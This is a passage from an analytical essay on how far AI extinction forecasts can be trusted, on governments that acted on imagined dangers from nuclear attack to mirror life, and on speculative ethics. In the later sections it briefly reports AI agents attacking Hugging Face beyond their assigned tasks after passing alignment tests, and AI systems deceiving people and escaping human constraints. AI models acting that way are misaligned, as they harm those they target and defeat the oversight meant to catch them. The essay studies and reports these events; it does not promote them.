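Our reader could ask people who forecast for a living or who study the danger, instead of building her own estimate. The largest attempt to collect their answers is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, and the other 80 were mostly specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally saw another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded careful forecasts and persuasive explanations. Because a correct forecast of extinction can't be rewarded afterwards, they also rewarded people for correctly predicting what the other participants would say.

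| By 2100 | Superforecasters' median | AI specialists' median |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |

Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. Both groups had read the same material and had good reason to persuade each other, so ignorance of the other side's case can't be the main reason they still disagreed. Each group also has a weakness. Many specialists chose their field because they were already worried about the danger, while the superforecasters had proved their skill on questions about the next year or so, when expecting little change is usually right.

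By 2025 the institute could check some of the short-term forecasts. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of that year, and specialists had given 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July. Both groups had also underestimated AI on other tests, the superforecasters by more. But across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate, and people who did well on the short-term questions were about as worried about extinction as the rest. These results are a reason to raise the superforecasters' estimates of AI's abilities, which concern step 1 of our reader's chain, but they don't show which group is right about extinction.

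The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in 2025, regularly asks several hundred specialists new questions to build up a record of their forecasts. In late 2025, the average expert gave a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress by 2030, meaning AI that outdoes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The average expert gave a 28 per cent chance of slow progress, in which AI is a useful assistant but changes much less. The specialists therefore did not regard a future like the middle part of AI 2027 as fanciful, although most expected something slower.

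### Whether any number is warranted

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster can get a probability by counting similar past cases, as insurers do, or by deriving it from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts. AI extinction has neither comparable cases nor such a theory, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement, and nobody can check whether people have any skill at judging events that have never happened. On this view, a figure like 3 per cent is only a feeling expressed as a number, and governments that rely on it give it more authority than it deserves.

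Our reader's calculation gives this argument some support. If she had chosen pessimistic but defensible values for her original four steps, such as 90, 70, 50 and 50 per cent, the product would have been about 16 per cent. With 50, 20, 15 and 10 per cent, it would have been 0.15 per cent. The two results differ by a factor of about a hundred, and applying the formula more carefully would not bring them much closer.

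*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives the usual reply by comparing AI to the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers warned against the 1986 launch without large statistical trials to draw on, and NASA still had to decide whether to launch. When doing nothing is one of the options, decision-makers have to work with rough and disputed probabilities because nothing better is available.

Suppose a government values avoiding a predicted disaster at $1 trillion, and could certainly prevent it for $1 billion. If money is all that matters, paying makes sense only if the chance of disaster is above 0.1 per cent. Officials who won't name a probability must still decide whether to pay, and so act as if the chance were above or below that figure. But their choice doesn't reveal exactly how likely they think the disaster is, since they might refuse to pay because they doubt that the measure would work, or because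 they think the money belongs to somebody else.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the number is too uncertain to quote as a finding, but it can still be good enough for some decisions. Our reader's whole range, from 0.15 to 16 per cent, is above the 0.1 per cent threshold, so she can support the $1 billion measure without knowing where in that range the true probability is. If the measure cost $50 billion, the threshold would be 5 per cent, which falls within her range, and her estimate of 3.4 per cent would be too uncertain to settle whether to support it.

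## What happened when governments acted on imagined dangers?

Governments have often acted on dangers that nobody had yet seen and whose probability nobody could estimate well. Some of these decisions were useful, and others created new dangers. To compare them fairly, we need to know where each scenario came from, what evidence supported it at the time, what officials did and what happened afterwards. We also need to check whether the scenario influenced decisions or only got attention, because a politician who reads a frightening story may do nothing about it.

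### Possibilities instead of probabilities

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the FBI and the US aviation authority received warnings that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons, but didn't act because they thought the plot highly unlikely. Investigators later called this a failure of imagination. In *The Rise of the Futurists*, a paper for the Brookings Institution think tank, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) argue that fear of another such failure explains why officials now ask for fictional scenarios about AI and other new technologies.

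Officials who plan by probabilities can mistakenly treat a small probability as zero, or consider only the problems they already know about. The sociologist Lee Clarke recommended possibilistic thinking, which means asking what could happen and how bad it would be, without first asking how likely it is. Montgomery and Nelson think this approach can counter both errors and suits cases where nobody knows the probability.

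But people still judge how likely a scenario is when planners don't mention probabilities. Officials who study a single scenario tend to anchor on it and adjust too little when they consider others. Frightened officials may ignore probability and treat whatever is possible as likely. Exotic scenarios also draw attention away from ordinary ones. Montgomery and Nelson give the example of an AI that exterminates humanity to make paperclips. They find this story extraordinarily implausible and think it distracts people from more likely dangers, such as an AI that deliberately seizes power.

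The extreme version is the "one per cent doctrine" of George W. Bush's administration, under which officials had to treat a threat as certain if there was a 1 per cent chance it was real. This gives such a threat a hundred times the weight its probability justifies, and it ignores the harm a mistaken response can do. Montgomery and Nelson blame the doctrine for the government's hypervigilance about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 and found no stockpiles.

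They advise governments to avoid these errors by commissioning varied scenarios, including some dull ones, from people who know the subject. Writers should say which ideas come from fiction and include threats that already exist. Each scenario should contain something new but otherwise change as little about the world as possible. A scenario in which an army adopts AI perfectly and immediately would break this rule, because armies buy and test equipment slowly.

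Most of this is sensible, but the rule about small changes works badly when a technology moves fast. By 2026, AI was writing almost all the code at the leading AI companies, a scenario that a careful panel might well have rejected in 2020. Montgomery and Nelson want scenarios to be restrained and creative, but they offer no test of how much restraint is too much.

### Surprise nuclear attack

Fear of a surprise attack was prominent in American nuclear policy for nearly the first five decades of the nuclear age, according to *Bolts from the Blue, Monsters Under the Bed* (McDonnell, 2017). The fear came partly from Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 and partly from analysts at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. *Cognitive Heuristics and American Security Policy* (Kanwisher, 1989) argued that mental shortcuts make bad arguments about security persist long after critics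 have exposed them. According to Kanwisher, as reported by Montgomery and Nelson, 90 per cent of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was highly unlikely.

The analysts may have studied surprise attacks so often because those were the hardest to survive, not because they thought nine in ten nuclear wars would begin this way. They also had some evidence of the danger. American bombers stood close together on a small number of bases, and in 1957 the Soviet Union had tested a missile that could cross an ocean. Some of their evidence was wrong, though. Many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, but by late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that it had only a few.

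The air force responded by keeping about a third of its bombers ready to take off within 15 minutes. From 1961 it also kept some bombers in the air around the clock, armed with nuclear weapons, until crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 scattered plutonium. Montgomery and Nelson, following Kanwisher and later work on nuclear command, argue that planning for a surprise attack put weapons on hair-trigger alert and produced procedures designed above all for speed. Both make an accidental or malicious launch more likely.

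On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American air defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet missile attack, and fighter planes took off. Within minutes officers checked the radars and satellites, which had detected nothing. The attack was a training scenario that had got into the live warning system by mistake.

Fear can also raise the risk of a deliberate attack. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether two rational opponents could talk themselves into war because each fears what the other fears. A much simpler model than his, with invented numbers, shows the idea. Suppose each side has a 2 per cent chance of attacking for its own reasons, and that fear adds half of whatever chance it gives to an attack by the other side. If both sides have the same chance *p* of attacking and judge each other correctly, then

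p = 2% + 0.5 × p

so *p* is 4 per cent, and fear has doubled the risk. If fear added nine-tenths instead of half, *p* would be 20 per cent.

The size of this effect depends on how much a country would lose by waiting. RAND's work on surprise attack also encouraged the United States to protect its missiles in concrete silos and hide others in submarines. Forces that can survive a first strike give a president time to check whether a warning is real. So the same scenario led to some measures that raised the risk of accidental war and others that lowered it.

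No nuclear war followed, and we can't tell how much of that was due to deterrence and how much to luck. The case against the planners is therefore only that, by preparing so thoroughly for one scenario, they increased the risk of another, a war that starts by mistake.

### Novels, films and war games

Some presidents have taken their scenarios directly from popular fiction. The table gives examples that Montgomery and Nelson collected.

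| Work | President | What he did |
|---|---|---|
| *The Day After*, a film about nuclear war | Reagan | Became more determined to reduce nuclear dangers |
| *WarGames*, a film about a military computer | Reagan | Asked whether the nuclear command system was secure |
| *Red Storm Rising*, a novel about a war in Europe | Reagan | Read it to prepare for the 1986 Reykjavik summit |
| *The Cobra Event*, a novel about an engineered virus | Clinton | Increased spending on biodefence |

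These cases vary a lot in how much influence they show. Reading a novel before a summit shows only attention unless somebody can point to a position that changed because of it. *The Day After* affected a president who already expected a nuclear Armageddon and had recently been briefed on the real war plan, so the film was at most one influence among several. The evidence is better for *WarGames*. The journalist Fred Kaplan has traced how Reagan's question led to a military review and then, in 1984, to a presidential directive on computer security.

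The novel *The Cobra Event* seems to have affected the biodefence budget, although its premise was biologically implausible. Biodefence may still have deserved the money, but only because of facts about real diseases that officials could have learned without the novel.

Defence ministries have also commissioned fiction. In 2005 the Canadian army published *Crisis in Zefra*, a story by the science fiction writer Karl Schroeder about peacekeepers in an imaginary African city. France's defence ministry set up a "Red Team" of novelists and illustrators to imagine threats between 2030 and 2060. In 2023 Britain's defence laboratory published short stories by P. W. Singer and August Cole. The pair had earlier written *Ghost Fleet*, a novel about a future war with China, to help the United States win such wars. It is hard to name a weapon that any of these governments bought or cancelled because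 of a story. France kept some of its scenarios secret, so some effects may not be publicly known.

In an exercise, unlike a novel, participants have to make decisions and can discover that they lack the means to carry them out. In June 2001 former senior American officials took part in Dark Winter, a simulated smallpox attack in which they had only about 12 million doses of vaccine for the whole country. Montgomery and Nelson write that the exercise showed leaders understood biological attacks poorly, hospitals couldn't take a sudden rush of patients, and state and federal governments would clash. These findings would hold for many epidemics, even if nobody ever releases smallpox.

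Other parts of Dark Winter were less reliable. Its designers assumed that each infected person would infect ten others, which is more than most estimates for smallpox. Later that year, the government ordered enough smallpox vaccine for every American. The exercise probably contributed to that decision, but we can't say how much, because by then there had been real terrorist attacks, including letters containing anthrax. In 2003 officials hoped to vaccinate about half a million health workers in advance, but only about 40,000 took part. Many refused because the vaccine had known side effects, while the attack remained hypothetical.

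### Grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler imagined molecular machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. If one of them could live on ordinary natural materials, it might spread like pollen and consume all living things. This became known as grey goo. Drexler illustrated the danger with a machine that copies itself every 1,000 seconds. In ten hours there is time for 36 doublings, so one machine becomes

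2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion

and within two days the copies would outweigh the Earth if they didn't run out of material first.

The arithmetic was correct, and tiny things can copy themselves, as bacteria do. But nobody had built such a machine or knew how to. In 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, nevertheless argued in *Wired* magazine that people should give up some lines of research in nanotechnology, genetics and robotics because they were too dangerous. Governments didn't follow his advice, and the United States greatly increased its spending on nanotechnology.

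Governments did ask for assessments of nanotechnology. In 2003 the US Congress ordered a study of responsible nanotechnology that would cover self-replicating machines. That year the British government also asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine the whole field. British newspapers were then reporting that Prince Charles feared grey goo. He later wrote that he had never used the phrase.

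The two academies reported in 2004 that they had found no evidence that anyone could make self-replicating machines of this kind in the foreseeable future. They were more concerned about ordinary nanoparticles, which manufacturers were already putting into products and which might be toxic. They recommended that regulators treat these as new chemicals and that companies avoid releasing them into the environment until scientists knew more.

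Drexler had changed his mind too. In a 2004 paper with Chris Phoenix, he argued that molecular factories wouldn't need machines that could live and reproduce in the wild. Such a machine would be very difficult to build, and somebody would have to do it on purpose, so a runaway accident was not the main worry. He also said he wished he had never used the term "grey goo". He still thought people might use advanced nanotechnology as a weapon.

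The governments handled this fairly well. They funded modest investigations before restricting anything, and the British one found a smaller danger that regulators could address. The sort of ban Joy wanted could have stopped a lot of useful chemistry and medicine, though critics of speculative nanotechnology ethics would add that the debate also used up attention. Nobody proved grey goo impossible, but the academies found no route to it, which is a good reason to give it low priority and to look again if a route appears.

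### Asteroids

Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Rendezvous with Rama* (1973) begins with an asteroid that destroys Padua and Verona in 2077. In the novel, governments then set up a project called Spaceguard to find other asteroids before they hit. In 1992 a group of scientists working for NASA proposed a telescope search for asteroids and named it the Spaceguard Survey, after the project in the novel.

Only the name clearly came from fiction. Scientists had already found craters left by large objects hitting the Earth. In 1980 Luis Alvarez and colleagues published evidence that an impact killed off the dinosaurs, and in 1989 an asteroid several hundred metres across passed unexpectedly close. The following year, Congress asked NASA to study the problem. In 1994, while politicians were still considering what to do, astronomers watched fragments of a comet crash into Jupiter.

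In 1998 NASA committed to finding, within ten years, 90 per cent of the nearby asteroids more than a kilometre across. It took slightly longer. By 2011 its scientists estimated that astronomers had found about 910 of the 980 or so that existed. None of those found was on course to hit the Earth in the next hundred years.

The survey greatly reduced the estimated risk without deflecting any asteroids. Suppose an asteroid this large hits Earth about every 500,000 years. Without a survey, the chance of an impact in the next century is about 1 in 5,000. If astronomers have found 93 per cent of these asteroids and ruled out an impact by any of them in that time, only the remaining 7 per cent could still hit, and the chance falls to about 1 in 70,000.

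Smaller asteroids are harder to find. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of those over 140 metres by 2020, but NASA had found fewer than half by then. The method still works for the ones astronomers find. In February 2025 NASA estimated that asteroid 2024 YR4 had a 3.1 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Astronomers kept measuring its orbit, and within days the estimate had dropped almost to zero. NASA had also shown in 2022 that it could change an asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it.

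Clarke's story was useful because it suggested a question that astronomers could answer with telescopes. Once they had begun their survey, nobody needed to ask how believable the destruction of Padua was. Researchers can't do a similar survey for AI, because they can't count the dangerous systems of 2035 or calculate what those systems will do.

### Mirror life

The mirror-life case concerns an organism that doesn't exist. Many molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, which are mirror images of each other. All known life uses left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. In principle, scientists could build a bacterium in which every molecule is reversed.

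Building mirror organisms was an attractive idea for years. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* reports that the geneticist George Church and his co-author Ed Regis proposed them as a safe basis for industry, because they couldn't catch natural diseases and, the two thought, wouldn't affect other life. A few scientists had worried much earlier. Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, cites a 1992 warning in *Science* that such organisms would be immune to attack from normal life. These worries had little effect on funders. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to researchers who hoped to design and build mirror cells.

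In the same year, Open Philanthropy began paying the biologist Kevin Esvelt to study risks that included mirror life, after a suggestion from its biosecurity staff (Ornes, *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*). In December 2024, 38 prominent biologists published a warning and a 299-page technical report, and called for a ban on research that could lead to mirror life (The New York Times, 2024). Some of them had previously tried to create it.

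They feared that the immune systems of people, animals and plants would not recognise a mirror bacterium, and that the viruses and microbes that normally kill bacteria couldn't attack it. If it escaped, it might spread around the world, and nobody could remove it.

Nobody can study a mirror bacterium, but Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, describe related evidence. Chemists have made mirror molecules for decades, and in one experiment researchers could still detect a strand of mirror DNA in pond water after a year, while ordinary DNA lasted a day. The common bacterium *E. coli* can live on nutrients that have no left-handed or right-handed form, so a mirror version wouldn't necessarily starve. Some people are born without part of the immune system that a mirror bacterium might evade, and in two such conditions, 40 per cent or more of patients die despite aggressive treatment.

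This is much better evidence than Drexler had for grey goo, but it is indirect, and Sweere works for an organisation set up to address the danger. The biologist Andrew Ellington told Scientific American, in *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, that a mirror bacterium would compete badly and probably wouldn't survive well. He also doubted that it was useful to raise an alarm so early. Some parts of the immune system don't depend on handedness, and a few existing antibiotics should still work.

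The warning soon affected research. Ireland reported that by February 2026, the people who issued it believed nobody was still trying to create mirror bacteria. Several American funders had said they wouldn't pay for such work, and a UNESCO committee had recommended a worldwide moratorium, but no major scientific body had imposed one. Some signatories of a later appeal argued in Think Global Health that scientists' self-restraint wasn't enough, because a determined person would be hard to stop once the technology existed.

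The U.S. government then barred federal agencies from funding the creation of mirror organisms, in its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026). Institutions that break the rules can lose federal money for up to five years. The policy doesn't mention the biologists' report, but a federal agency had paid for this kind of work only seven years before, so the biologists' warning very probably influenced the decision.

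The ban appears only in footnotes to a much wider policy on research that makes microbes more dangerous. The American Society for Microbiology objects that some of the banned categories are so broad that they will make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The policy mostly doesn't restrict privately funded research, and the government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop all research of this kind.

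Researchers have given up little so far by holding back. "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" puts the technology at least a decade away, and chemists can still make the individual mirror molecules that might become medicines. The difficult decisions are about steps in between, such as building a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. A mirror ribosome could make some drugs easier to manufacture, but would also bring a mirror cell closer.

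Researchers are also trying to replace the story with measurements, as astronomers did. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has listed experiments that could show, without anyone building mirror bacteria, whether an immune system would detect them. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, who works there, told Ireland that the results might show that the risk is lower than people had thought.

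RAND has used scenarios about mirror life to test existing rules. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe says that scientists and officials often first think self-regulation will be enough, but react very differently after hearing the scenarios. They may have noticed real gaps in the rules. But Tversky and Kahneman's experiments suggest that a detailed story would probably have made the danger seem more likely even if they hadn't, so their change of mind is not evidence about mirror bacteria.

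### AI 2027 in politics

The vice president says he has read AI 2027, but it is hard to find a decision that it changed. Its authors now take part in policy debates directly. In August 2026, members of the AI Futures Project published tentative proposals for regulating AI in the United States, and in September Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on disaster management.

In the five-minute talk, which he published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo did not mention AI 2027 and argued mostly from things that had already happened. About a thousand AI agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, although, he said, they knew that this went beyond their assigned tasks. The agents had earlier done reasonably well on alignment tests. He also told the senators that he put the chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 at 50 per cent. The only story he mentioned was *Jurassic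 Park*. Outside investigators had been allowed to examine just one of several incidents, and he compared them to people who may ask about one dinosaur escape but not the others.

He asked the government to make AI companies be much more open and use less of their computing power for AI research. He cited recent estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of their computing power this way, and suggested 10 per cent as an example. Both requests fit the plot of AI 2027, but a senator could judge them without having read it. Another witness, Marius Hobbhahn of the testing company Apollo Research, wrote in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026) that worries about AI systems deceiving people to pursue their own goals used to be confined to thought experiments, but no longer are.

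Other political reactions that autumn also followed incidents. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would punish some work on superintelligence with up to 20 years in prison. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reports that Congress was doing little to pass laws on AI at the time. Public fear was already widespread. *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity. President Trump nevertheless dismissed the AI companies' own calls for a slowdown as part of a conspiracy.

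Chinese officials have discussed similar dangers. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet, though it is not a law. The essay resembles the story AI 2027 but didn't necessarily draw on it, as people have written about intelligence explosions since the 1960s.

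AI 2027 may have helped Kokotajlo be heard and helped some officials see sooner what the incidents could mean. Memoirs or internal papers might one day confirm this. For now, there is better public evidence that the incidents influenced politicians than that the scenario did.

### Why some responses went better

Responses went best when officials used the scenario as a reason to investigate. The asteroid survey would have been worthwhile even if it had found an asteroid on its way to Earth, as would the British nanotechnology report if it had found a route to grey goo. In the case of Iraq, the government treated a suspicion as fact, although weapons inspectors were in the country and could have continued their work.

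What a response does if the scenario is wrong also matters. An unnecessary telescope wastes some money. Banning mirror bacteria unnecessarily means giving up an organism that nobody has yet built, and a government could lift the ban later. Keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air was dangerous every day, whether or not the Soviet Union was planning an attack. Dark Winter's lessons about hospitals also applied to natural epidemics, but vaccinating people against smallpox in advance made sense only if an attack was fairly likely.

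The strength of the initial evidence for a danger mattered less than one might expect. Fear of surprise attack led to some harmful decisions, even though Pearl Harbor was a real precedent. Fear of grey goo had almost no evidence behind it, but did little damage because governments asked experts before they acted.

These patterns are suggestive, but they don't tell us how often governments are right to act on imagined dangers. The cases are famous and were picked because their outcomes differed. Historians seldom write about scares that officials ignored or plans for disasters that never came. Successful prevention is also hard to recognise. If nobody builds a mirror bacterium, we won't know whether the warning saved millions of lives or stopped a harmless experiment.

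There are also far too few cases to estimate a success rate. If we counted two of the four main ones as successes and two as failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 93 per cent, even if the four had been drawn at random from all the cases in history.

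## Does speculation take attention away from present problems?

Discussing a scenario can do harm even if no government acts on it, because the people discussing it could be working on something else. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made this complaint about nanotechnology debates in *If and Then* (2007), and critics of AI scenarios now make it about AI. He was right that many debates about remote technologies rest on a mistake in reasoning, but the evidence that these debates leave present problems neglected is much weaker.

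### From a possibility to a duty

Nordmann criticises speculative ethics, his name for ethical debate about technologies that may never exist. According to *Against nanoethics*, a blogger's account of a meeting on the ethics of human enhancement, he began by telling the group he wasn't really in favour of studying the subject at all.

Nordmann objects to sentences that begin with a mere possibility and end with a duty to act now. His clearest example is about ageing. If people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. This is true, but Nordmann thinks it easily turns into the claim that anyone who doubts that research can bring immortality soon is complicit in murder. That claim leaves out how likely the research is to succeed, and when.

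Nordmann supports the example with a remark by Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research on ageing and sees no difference between preventing a death through medicine and preventing it by defeating ageing. This remark is much milder than an accusation of murder, so the example is partly Nordmann's exaggeration. But he found other examples, including a 2006 conference where lawyers and data protection experts discussed the privacy of brain images on the assumption that the most extravagant claims of neuroscience were true.

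People skip the question of likelihood partly because they confuse what physics allows with what anyone can build. No known law of nature forbids Drexler's molecular factories, for example, but nobody knows how to build one. Nordmann contrasts such cases with global warming. People first satisfied themselves that the warming was real and then looked for ways to slow it, and nobody, he wrote, was calling for an ethics of life under water. In 2023 Australia signed a treaty with the island state of Tuvalu that lets some islanders move to Australia each year and recognises Tuvalu's statehood however much sea-level rise affects its land. Scientists had already established that the warming was real, so the treaty followed the order Nordmann recommends.

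He also argues that ethical concern is scarce. *Mind the gap revisited* (Nordmann and Rip, 2009) develops this point. In 2003 three researchers in Toronto had warned that the ethics of nanotechnology was lagging behind the science. Six years later the subject had its own journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports, but Nordmann and Rip thought most of this work was too futuristic. Ethicists worried about implants that would read people's thoughts, and mostly overlooked deep-brain stimulation, a treatment for Parkinson's disease that can also alter a patient's mood and even personality. They also said little about remote monitoring, although it was likely to change how patients deal with doctors and hospitals.

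Nordmann and Rip also pointed out that ethicists make a technology's promises more credible when they debate its dangers, so its most visionary promoters are often the first to call for ethical debate. Hardly anyone has a reason to check those promises, and Nordmann and Rip urged ethicists to start doing so.

These are good examples of neglect, but they don't show that speculation caused it. Nordmann and Rip don't count the speculative papers, and we can't tell whether the people who wrote them would otherwise have studied deep-brain stimulation. The total amount of attention also wasn't fixed. It had grown enormously in six years, and some of the newcomers probably came because the visions were exciting.

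### What the mistake shows about probability

Nordmann's argument shows that some people have skipped the question of how likely a technology is, but it doesn't settle that question. For example, "If machines could act on their own we would need new laws, so we need new laws" is a bad argument whether such machines are five years away or five hundred.

Nordmann sometimes wrote as if the argument proved more. He accused Bostrom of inferring equal probability from a lack of certainty. Bostrom had said in 2006 that assuming AI is impossible or thousands of years away was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite, and that people should therefore consider that intelligent machines might exist within 50 years. The passage Nordmann quotes offers no evidence about AI. But a possibility is worth considering if its probability isn't negligible, even if it's well below 50%, and twenty years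 later Bostrom's advice looks sound.

Two of Nordmann's examples have come much closer to reality since 2007. One was a direct link between brains and computers. He quoted the minutes of a workshop, according to which paralysed patients could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits a minute, or about five letters, in 2006. At a similar rate of progress, according to the minutes, they might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020.

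Nordmann was right to distrust this projection, because neither reading of "a similar rate" gives the workshop's date. If the speed had kept growing twentyfold every four years, patients would have overtaken ordinary speech before 2014. If it had kept gaining the same number of bits each year, they would have reached about 22 letters a minute by 2020.

But something close to the technology did arrive. In 2023 researchers at Stanford University reported that a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly had produced 62 words a minute through electrodes in her brain, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. About one word in four was wrong. In 2025 a related team decoded sentences that people only imagined saying, with up to 74 per cent accuracy, and tested a mental password to keep the device from picking up private thoughts. So a privacy question that Nordmann had listed as speculation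 became a design problem within 18 years. He could reply that these devices need surgery and the patient's cooperation, and that they help people with paralysis instead of giving anyone new powers, a distinction he had insisted on.

His other example was machine agency. Some futurists had argued that if machines acted increasingly on their own, countries would have to change their criminal codes to hold machines responsible. By 2026, as Kokotajlo told the Senate, AI agents were attacking companies in ways that went beyond their assigned tasks. The futurists had picked an important subject, but so far they have been wrong about the legal question it raises. Legislators now have to decide who is responsible for these attacks, and the bill from Sanders and Casar would send people to prison, not machines.

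People made the same kind of argument about stopping ageing and about building almost anything from molecules, and nobody can yet do either. The form of the argument therefore didn't help anyone in 2007 predict which of these technologies would arrive, though evidence about each one might have.

### Roache and Grunwald

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that whether a concern is speculative is not the real issue. She argued that people should direct their effort towards what is most valuable, whether it lies in the present or the future. According to *Speculative Ethics*, by King, Whitaker and Jones, her main argument is that some speculative possibilities would be very harmful or very beneficial, and we need ethical analysis of future possibilities to tell which to avoid and which to pursue. If ethicists wait until a technology is imminent, scientists will have developed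 it without moral guidance.

King and colleagues, who mostly side with Nordmann, answer that Roache's argument would require ethicists to examine infinitely many possibilities. That seems too strong. A doctor can decide whom to see first without examining everybody in the waiting room at length, and ethicists can likewise dismiss most possibilities quickly. But they need some way of sorting them, which Roache's general advice doesn't supply.

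Roache gave examples of unlikely outcomes that people rightly take seriously. One was that the Large Hadron Collider might create a black hole, a fear that led to a lawsuit. King and colleagues object that the lawsuit shows only that the plaintiffs were worried, and that banning everything with a tiny chance of catastrophe would rule out most chemistry. They are right about the ban, but physicists did investigate the black holes, for example in Mangano and Giddings's study, and a few papers cost very little compared with a collider.

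Another example is a child trapped in a cave. Most people would want to send rescuers even if the rescue would probably fail. King and colleagues imagine several children in different caves, with too few rescuers for every cave, and say the rescuers should go where they are most likely to succeed. This is reasonable when each cave holds one child, but if one cave held twenty, it might be better to send rescuers there even if they were less likely to succeed.

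Roache also used the example of bacteria that resist every antibiotic, which she regarded as a future problem worth working on now. King and colleagues reply that resistant bacteria were already killing people, so work on the present problem would also have prepared for the future one. This is a fair point about antibiotics, and it suggests looking for work that helps with both present and future problems, but it doesn't cover dangers with no present version. King and colleagues' position is close to Roache's anyway, since they accept that some unlikely possibilities deserve attention and ask only that people weigh them against current problems, starting with a preference for the current ones.

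Their longest example, cryonics, shows how hard it is to separate present problems from future ones. Cryonics companies store dead people at very low temperatures in the hope that future doctors will revive them. If revival is practically impossible, the pressing question is whether the companies are misleading their customers. If it has a reasonable chance of working, the questions are about patients' consent and care. Even someone who cares only about today's customers therefore has to judge how likely revival is.

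Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher who works on technology assessment, argued in 2010 that Nordmann and Rip confuse applied ethics with exploratory philosophy, according to *Assessing Expectations* (Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink, 2011). He proposed a division of labour between the two. Applied ethics helps people make decisions, so it needs fairly reliable knowledge of the consequences. Exploratory philosophy examines what a vision assumes, what it would mean for our idea of a human being, and how much anyone knows about it. Speculation is acceptable in exploratory philosophy as long as nobody presents the results as advice. A commentary from the Oxford Martin School similarly argues that idealised examples of a technology can produce theoretical knowledge but no practical recommendations.

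Nordmann did not object to this use of speculation. He thought visions of immortality were useful for asking who we are and what we want, as long as nobody has to believe them. Exploration can also identify subjects for applied ethics. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* argues that speculative thinking raises questions about computing that people might not otherwise ask. Grunwald's division works less well when a technology is developing quickly, because somebody has to decide when to stop exploring and start advising, and if they wait until the consequences are well known, the advice may come too late.

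### Ways to grade plausibility

Grunwald agreed that people need criteria for separating mere speculation from more plausible futures, and others have tried to supply them. *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies* (Brey, 2012) divides the subject into three levels. The technology level concerns features that nearly every use will share. Before anyone had built a nuclear power station, it was clear that any design would leave radioactive waste. The artifact level concerns the things people make with a technology, such as reactors, bombs and smoke detectors, and the application level concerns how particular people use them.

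Brey thinks ethicists need few forecasts at the technology level, because engineers can tell them most of what they need to know. For the other two levels, he recommends existing forecasts, surveys and discussions with a range of experts. He even allows science fiction as a source of ideas, if someone then checks whether the ideas are feasible and plausible. He admits that such forecasts will always miss some things and include others that never happen.

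His first level is useful for AI because it doesn't depend on a detailed scenario. Developers train current systems on examples and can't directly inspect or set all the aims that result. That problem exists whether or not Chinese spies steal a model, as they do in AI 2027, and people can work on it without believing that scenario.

Lucivero and colleagues break each promise about a technology into claims about feasibility, usability and desirability. Their example is a chip that would let men test their fertility at home by counting sperm cells. One can also ask whether the AI researcher in AI 2027 would be feasible, usable and desirable.

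| Claim | Home fertility test | AI that does AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Can the chip tell sperm from other particles? | Can it find useful ideas, or only test other people's? |
| Usability | Will men follow the steps correctly at home? | Will companies act on its results without checking them? |
| Desirability | Do patients want privacy more than a doctor's help? | Who gains, and who carries the risk? |

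They advise ethicists to visit laboratories, where researchers talk about doubts that don't appear in press releases, and to ask likely users about the second claim. They also add a criticism that Nordmann missed, which is that people who promise new technologies often overstate what will work but underestimate how much morality will change, because they assume that people will keep their present values. The contraceptive pill, for instance, changed attitudes to sex as well as birth rates. An ethicist who judges a future technology entirely by today's values may therefore be speculating badly in another way.

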